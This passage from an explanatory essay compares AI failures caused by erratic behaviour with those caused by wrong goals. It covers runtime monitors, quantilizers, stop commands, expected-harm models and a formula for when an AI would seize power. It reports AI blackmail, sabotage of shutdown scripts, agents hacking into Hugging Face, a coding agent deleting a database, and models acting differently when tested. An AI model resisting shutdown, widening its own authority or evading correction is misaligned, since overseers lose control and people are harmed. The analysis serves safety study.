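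Writing several versions of a program also costs more than writing one. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on the work of the computer scientist Lui Sha, compares ways to spend a fixed budget. It assumes that a program's failure rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the effort that goes into it. If a program that uses the whole budget has a 90% chance of completing a mission, three versions that each get a third of the budget have a 73% chance each. A majority vote among them succeeds only 82% of the time, even if their errors are independent. A program a tenth as complex, made with half the budget, has a 98% chance of completing the mission.

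The slides' conclusion that diverse versions are less reliable than a single program is too general, because three independent versions succeed 99.7% of the time when the single program succeeds 99% of the time. But the simple program does better in both cases.

A simple program usually can't do the whole job, but it may be able to keep the system safe. In Sha's Simplex design, a complex controller that doesn't need to be verified runs the plant in normal operation. A monitor switches control to a simple, verified backup when the plant nears the edge of the region in which the backup can keep it safe.

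Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why this region must be smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't crashed, but no controller can save it. If the backup slows the delivery van at a rate a, and an obstacle is a distance d ahead, the van's speed v is safe only if

v² ≤ 2 × a × d

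If the van brakes at 5 metres per second squared and a parked lorry is 10 metres ahead, the van must travel at no more than 10 metres per second to stop in time. The monitor has to switch slightly before the van reaches that limit, because the brakes take time to act.

American F-16 fighters carry a backup of this kind for their pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor told him three times to recover. The automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *GURU* describes the later use of the Simplex design in flight control and spacecraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues,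 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks while the system runs. In its case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

A backup controller protects against both dangers because it takes over whenever the main controller is about to become unsafe, whatever the cause. Engineers can also replace the main controller with a more complex one without repeating the safety proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for learned controllers because realistic ones still can't be completely verified.

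But the design needs written limits on the plant's state, an accurate model of how the plant moves, and a safe state to fall back to. Cars can stop, aeroplanes can circle and spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. For an office agent, nobody can list all the states that would harm the firm or predict how its customers will react to an email, and halting halfway through a transfer of records may be worse than finishing it. Even on the road, the monitor needs accurate information about the car and its surroundings. A backup that relied on the Cruise taxi's own perception would have had no information indicating that the car should stay still, because the software had lost track of the woman underneath.

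As with a certificate, a competent controller can still do any harm that the written limits don't cover. If the limits prohibited only collisions, the van could repeatedly force pedestrians off the pavement without triggering the backup.

### Choosing at random from the good actions

Another way to reduce harm from a bad proxy is to optimize it less. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a system that starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the ways human couriers drive a route. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with common actions more likely than rare ones.

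Discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/q. The system can't choose anything that ordinary couriers never do, so

expected harm ≤ ordinary expected harm / q

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to forbid.

Suppose q is 0.01 and one ordinary trip in 100,000 saves time by driving on the pavement. If all of those trips are among the most punctual 1%, the quantilizer will drive on the pavement on one trip in 1,000. A van that maximized punctuality would do so whenever that was fastest. The table shows how the limit changes with q.

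| Fraction kept (q) | Optimization power, at least | Trips on the pavement, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 1 in 100 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | Every trip |

The quantilizer trades optimization power for randomness. Which of the good actions it will take is unpredictable, and its choice will often change from one time to the next. This reduces the danger of a wrong goal by making the controller somewhat more erratic, though only among things that people already do. The best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues studied has a similar limit. An answer can be selected only if it is one of the n drafts, so its chance of being selected is at most n times its chance of being produced in a single draft.

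The guarantee is weak when ordinary behaviour is harmful. If human couriers injure someone on one trip in 10,000, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could injure someone on one trip in 100. This worst case would occur only if all the injuries happened on the most punctual 1% of trips, but couriers in a hurry probably do cause more injuries per trip.

Long tasks weaken this safeguard further. If the system chooses each action separately, a harm that takes three unusual actions in a row can become a million times as likely (100 × 100 × 100). Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 100, but requires a realistic distribution of whole plans. Actions that are harmless when one courier takes them may also do damage when a fleet of thousands does.

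Finally, the method helps little with tasks that people can hardly ever do. If one ordinary attempt in a billion would solve a problem, q must be about a billionth for the system to be likely to solve it, and the guarantee then allows up to a billion times the ordinary harm. Even for easier work, a company whose competitors maximize their scores would have reason to keep lowering q.

### Limits on authority

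An agent without permission to delete backups can't delete them, whether by mistake or to save money. Halving the van's top speed cuts the energy of its fastest collisions to a quarter, whether it swerves into someone or hits them while driving on the pavement. These limits can be set without knowing why the controller might fail. They also don't require a model of everything it might affect, so they are more practical than a Simplex backup for an office agent.

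Limits on a controller's authority stop working when the controller can widen that authority, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked into Hugging Face. An erratic controller might find a gap in its restrictions by accident, but a capable one pursuing a goal that they block will search for gaps and try each in turn. A limit's success against weaker models is therefore poor evidence that it will hold against stronger ones.

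An AI can also do harm without gaining extra authority. The models in Anthropic's blackmail scenario needed only the email access they already had. Small permissions can add up. If a firm lets each agent spend $100 without approval, 10,000 copies with the same fault could spend $1 million before anybody noticed.

Firms also have a reason to loosen the limits, because an agent that needs approval for every step saves little work. A long record of success makes this tempting. But 3,000 faultless tasks can't rule out a disaster once in every 10,000 tasks, and a record built under tight limits doesn't show what the agent would do without them.

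### A stop command

A person can halt a controller without knowing whether it is confused or pursuing the wrong goal, but they must notice the problem in time. The X-15-3 began to break up within 17 seconds of the start of its limit cycle, and the software in Tempe gave the operator a fifth of a second's warning. When the harm is slower, such as when an agent moves records to the wrong country, there is plenty of time to stop the agent, but it may be that nobody notices the problem.

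Stopping also has to be safe, as it was when Cruise's staff kept the taxi still after the crash. But during the San Francisco power cut, the stationary cars were the problem. An unstable aircraft like the X-29 would break up if its controller switched off, so its stop command has to hand control to a backup.

The last condition separates the two dangers. An erratic controller may fail to respond to a stop command, but it won't plan to evade one. A capable controller with a wrong goal has a reason to prevent the stop, like Omohundro's chess-playing robot. The reasoning models that sabotaged a shutdown script mostly allowed the shutdown once their instructions gave it priority. This is encouraging, but it relies on the model's obedience. People need a stop command most when a model no longer obeys. A switch that cuts the computer's power doesn't depend on obedience, and it works as long as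 the model has no copy running elsewhere and can't persuade the person at the switch not to use it.

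## What decides which danger is greater, and what do experts expect?

The chance of failure is only part of what makes one danger greater than another. A rare failure that nobody can stop may do more harm than thousands of ordinary mistakes. A simple model multiplies five quantities:

expected harm = N × F × D × K × (1 − C)

N is the number of tasks people give to AI systems in a year, F is the chance that a task ends in failure, and D is the damage one failure does if nobody intervenes. C is the chance that somebody corrects the failure before it does damage. K accounts for correlation by comparing the total damage with what the same number of failures would do if they happened independently.

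If the damage from separate failures just adds up, K is 1 even when they all happen at once. K is higher when failures make one another worse. Suppose a firm runs 100 agents, each of which fails on one day in 100, and a day's damage in units is the square of the number of failures. If the agents fail independently, the average damage is about 2 units a day. If they all fail together on one day in 100, the damage that day is 10,000 units, so the average is 100 units a day and K is about 50.

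### How capability changes each term

People give more work to better systems, so N rises for both dangers. The effect on F depends on the danger. Erratic failures become rarer on any given task as a system improves, although people then set it harder tasks. Failures from a wrong goal may not become rarer, because training doesn't correct flaws in the objective.

The two dangers differ most clearly in the damage per failure. An erratic agent's authority roughly limits the harm it can do. If it can spend $100 without approval, one failure costs about $100 at most, and usually less, because only a few of the possible uses of that authority do the most harm. Suppose one in a million of the actions an agent could take with a firm's accounts would ruin the firm. An agent acting at random will almost certainly miss such an action, but an agent with 20 bits of optimization power can find it if its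 goal ranks the outcome highly. A competent agent may also gain authority that nobody gave it, for instance by finding a password or persuading an employee to share one.

An agent's permissions set only an approximate limit on the harm its erratic behaviour can cause. An agent with permission to send a single email can leak a password in it, and its permissions don't limit what the recipient does next. Firms also raise the limit when they trust a better agent with larger accounts.

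Random errors differ between copies of a model, so they tend not to coincide, whereas a wrong goal learned in training is present in every copy. But erratic copies can also fail together if something that triggers errors in all of them reaches them on the same day.

Both erratic agents and agents with wrong goals may become harder to correct, since people check a trusted agent less often and have less time to stop a faster one. Only an agent with a wrong goal has a reason to make correction harder still, by hiding what it has done or preventing people from stopping it, and a more capable agent is better able to do this.

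### Two cases with invented numbers

The table compares the two dangers in two imaginary situations, using illustrative figures. In the first, the agents can't exceed the authority that firms give them. In the second, firms give more capable agents ten times as much work. These agents make a tenth as many erratic errors per task, but one with a wrong goal can break into accounts it was never meant to use.

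| | Confined agents, erratic | Confined agents, wrong goal | Agents that gain authority, erratic | Agents that gain authority, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year (N) | 1 million | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chance of failure (F) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Damage per failure (D) | $10,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Correlation factor (K) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
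| Chance of correction (C) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Expected harm a year | $1 million | $50,000 | $1 million | $50 million |

Erratic behaviour does 20 times as much harm as wrong goals in the first case, but wrong goals do 50 times as much in the second. The order reverses because a competent agent is assumed to be able to gain authority, which raises the damage per failure. The extra work and better reliability alone would narrow the gap but not close it. If each failure still did $50,000 of damage, wrong goals would cost $500,000 in the second case, half as much as erratic errors.

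If the agent could also evade correction, so that people stopped only half of its failures instead of 90%, the last figure would rise to $250 million.

Averages like these work for losses that a firm can survive and learn from, but they are a poor guide to a loss that ends the firm, or worse, because nobody is then left to update the estimates.

### Muddled systems that are still powerful

Much of the disagreement among researchers is about which of these terms will change most. Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues, who ran the "Hot Mess" experiments, expect very capable systems to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents. Sohl-Dickstein also argues, apart from the measurements, that an erratic model would give its makers more warning. Its faults would show at every stage of development, so they would have many chances to correct it, whereas a model with a slightly wrong but perfectly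 consistent goal might cooperate until the difference began to matter, and then turn on people.

Critics doubt that erratic behaviour would be easy to notice. It might appear only in untested conditions, and a very capable system could pretend to be more erratic than it is.

Critics also deny that incoherence makes a powerful system safe. People contradict and sabotage themselves, yet they have built roads across the world, and the survival of gorillas depends on human decisions. In Sohl-Dickstein's own survey, the United States Congress ranked among the least coherent institutions. One critic argues that if Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would still gather resources and protect its position, because these help with nearly any aim, including conflicting ones. A system good enough at bringing about outcomes is dangerous if people can't choose the outcomes, however incoherent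 its aims are.

Another reply is that developers will train for coherence and ability together, because an agent that abandons projects halfway will lose customers to one that finishes them. This is a good reason to expect agents to work coherently within a task, but it doesn't show that their goals will be wrong.

Sohl-Dickstein is closer to his critics than the argument about coherence suggests. He has said that people losing control of a collection of hot messes seems worryingly plausible. They still disagree about whether the harm would serve a lasting goal, and so whether the systems would work to protect that goal.

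### Alien goals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI systems to competently pursue goals that people would find alien. They argue that developers grow an AI system more than they design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and the goals it ends up with may be far from what earned reward. Similarly, evolution shaped people to like energy-rich food, but people invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that training on hard problems favours persistence, so the system will come to act as though it wants things. In their view, a superintelligent system would take resources that people need to live, and nobody would get a second attempt.

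The comparison with evolution is imperfect because developers can test a system, find a wrong goal and train it again, whereas nobody inspected the products of evolution. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a few per cent of levels largely corrected the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can practise only on systems too weak to defeat them, and that the method must work the first time on a system that could. In terms of the model, their forecast requires the chance of correction to fall close to zero before anybody has found the wrong goal. If weaker systems reveal their goals through failures that people survive, developers get many attempts.

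### When taking power would pay

Carlsmith has set out more exactly when a system would try to take power that nobody gave it. Some of his conditions concern agency. The system must make plans, consider plans that involve taking power, and stick to a plan long enough to complete it. It must also care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a program, for example, has no time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. Carlsmith expects companies to build systems that meet most of these conditions, but he is less sure about the time horizon because many useful tasks are short.

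His other condition is that taking power must be the system's best option overall, not just useful. He compares the system to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and has an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants money she would have to spend on the run, minds lying and stealing, and fears prison.

Carlsmith gives no formula, but one can write the comparison as

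p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × L > S

where p is the chance of success, A the value the system places on the power, I its dislike of what it would have to do to get it, L its loss if it fails, and S the value of continuing to behave. Suppose A is 10, I is 2, L is 20 and S is 5. With an even chance of success, the left side is −6, so the system behaves. With a 95% chance it is 6.6, and the system tries to take power. It changes course once p passes about 89%, although its goals are the same throughout.

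This supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, that a long record of good behaviour by a weaker system, or by the same system under tighter limits, may show only that the system expected misbehaviour to fail. The risk of failure from a wrong goal can therefore rise suddenly as capability grows, whereas erratic errors on a given task tend to become gradually rarer.

The formula also suggests remedies besides perfect goals or perfect confinement. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Similarly, monitoring lowers p, and training can raise I even if the system's other goals remain flawed. He thinks discussions of AI safety have neglected such combinations.

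They would fail against a system that could take over easily in many ways. Its p would be close to 1, and its I would be close to zero because it could pick a route it didn't mind. The condition would then reduce to A > S, so even a slight preference for power would be enough. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent would have this advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. But he also expects it to arrive in a world full of AI systems almost as capable, which people could use to restrain it. Those systems, however, might join it or independently stop obeying people.

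### Normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI systems will get that far. (Kapoor also worked on the study that measured agents' reliability in twelve ways.) They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because organisations took time to adapt. They also distinguish capability from power. A system has to work well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones, and one that took its instructions too literally would fail in the minor roles. People can keep control with methods they already use elsewhere, such as audits, monitoring and computer security. In the model's terms, authority still limits the damage per failure, and the chance of correction stays high.

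The history of driverless taxis partly supports them. Regulators and companies restricted fleets after accidents, and Cruise went out of business. But minor roles are a weak test for wrong goals. The pavement van, for example, would do well on quiet streets, and some models behave better when their output states that they are being tested. Firms also don't always wait for proof before giving a system authority. Replit's coding assistant had enough to delete a user's production database. Systems can also gain access that nobody granted, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

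People have also adopted AI quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had spread faster than the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. This is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than it looks, because their argument depends on how fast people adopt uses like letting an agent run a power grid, which is very different from asking a chatbot for a recipe.

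### Tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have asked about the power grid first, because he explained disasters by how a system's parts fit together. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In some systems, the parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. Some are also tightly coupled, which means one event quickly triggers the next and there is little slack to stop the sequence. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, even with good parts and careful staff. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions.

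Waymo's school-bus fault fits the first half of this description, because it arose from a rule and a prediction method that had each seemed sound. But one car passing a bus doesn't cause the next car to do so, whereas an agent that trades shares or balances an electricity supply could set off other automatic systems within seconds.

Tight coupling raises K and lowers C, which can again reverse which danger is greater. If erratic failures in the second invented case set one another off and K rose to 100, they would cost $100 million a year, twice as much as the agents with wrong goals. Which danger is greater would then depend on where firms had put the agents.

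Researchers who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers disagreed with Perrow's pessimism. They found organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents, through constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because it sets no limit on how long a system can run before an accident. It is more useful as a guide to where failures will spread, and it applies to wrong goals too. In a tightly coupled system, one small action by a competent agent can have large effects before anybody can respond.

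### A powerful agent whose goals change between runs

The office agent that deleted backups on one run and moved customer records on another was both skilful and erratic. Suppose its successor is far more capable but still adopts a different goal on each run.

An AI controller whose goals vary from run to run is as dangerous within a single run as any other competent agent. Money, access to more computers and freedom from monitoring could be useful for very different goals, and a run that lasts for days may give the controller time to obtain them.

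The agent would struggle with plans that take several runs, because it would fail Carlsmith's condition that a system must stick to its plan. Suppose each run adopts one of ten goals at random. A plan that needs five runs in a row survives only if the next four share the first one's goal, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000. The first run could leave notes, but later runs would have no reason of their own to follow them. A run that managed to retrain the model, or to rewrite the instructions for later runs, might pass its goal on to all of them, and the agent's long plans could then succeed.

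Copies that run at the same time have a similar problem. Carlsmith writes that AI systems may work together because they want the same thing or because they strike a deal that serves each of them. Copies of one model are more likely than unrelated systems to share long-term goals, but they would not share them if each wanted power for itself. Copies with different goals would have to find willing partners, agree on how to divide the gains, and trust one another to keep the agreement. A firm that monitors their messages makes each step harder, and any copy with nothing to gain might report the rest.

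A single AI could cause some disasters alone. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of an AI, and any goal has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If all the copies share one goal, there is a 99% chance that none is dangerous and a 1% chance that all are. If each copy has its own goal, about ten are dangerous, and the chance that at least one is exceeds 99.99%. The average number of dangerous copies is ten either way. Varied goals are therefore much worse than a shared goal if one copy can cause a catastrophe, and much safer if it takes hundreds of copies working together.

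### What 272 experts expected

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the ratings covered the following five years. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

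Two of the 24 risks correspond roughly to the dangers compared here. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines one as AI that acts against human goals, especially those of its designers or users. The other, lack of capability or robustness, covers AI that fails to perform reliably under varying conditions.

The experts gave AI pursuing its own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks, and 9% if they made practical, affordable efforts. With those efforts, lack of capability or robustness had a chance of between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance and only five others stayed above 10%. These two ratings differed by at most about four points, which is too little to rank them given how uncertain such averages are. For example, the 95%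 interval for weapons and cyberattacks without extra measures ran from 15.1% to 27.5%.

Neither risk was among the five with the highest average severity. AI with dangerous capabilities was one of those five and had the highest chance of catastrophe without extra measures, at 21.5%. It includes harm from misuse, wrong goals and malfunctions, so its ranking doesn't show which of the two dangers worried the experts more.

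The experts understood the question very differently, judging by their written reasons. One predicted that by 2030 agents would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, long enough for a system with wrong goals to carry out a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Another expected many narrow agents, each pursuing its own target, to do economic and social damage on a smaller scale. Some doubted that AI has goals at all. One expert thought unreliable AI could cause a catastrophe if it ran critical infrastructure or defence systems with no fallback, which is close to Perrow's concern.

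Their categories also overlapped. One expert counted a coding agent that deleted part of a live database as a case of AI pursuing its own goal, because the agent was following a subtask it had set itself. The researchers who measured agents' reliability had cited the very similar Replit incident as a reliability failure. If the experts put such accidents in different categories, the two ratings partly measure the same thing.

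Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. 125 experts rated the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, and people who choose to study that subject may be more worried about it than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but one tournament counted only disasters that killed at least 800 million people.

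The definition of a catastrophe also complicates this comparison. A faulty AI system that stopped payments across several countries might cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and it would count the same as an AI takeover. Experts could therefore give two risks equal ratings while having vastly different amounts of harm in mind.

### The International AI Safety Report on loss of control

The 2026 International AI Safety Report also covers both dangers, in separate sections on reliability and loss of control in its chapter on malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

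That judgement dates from February 2026, when, by their account, coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. Five months later, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. This was far from a permanent loss of control, but the agents did gain authority that nobody had given them. In the invented cases, assuming that agents gain such authority reversed the order of the dangers.
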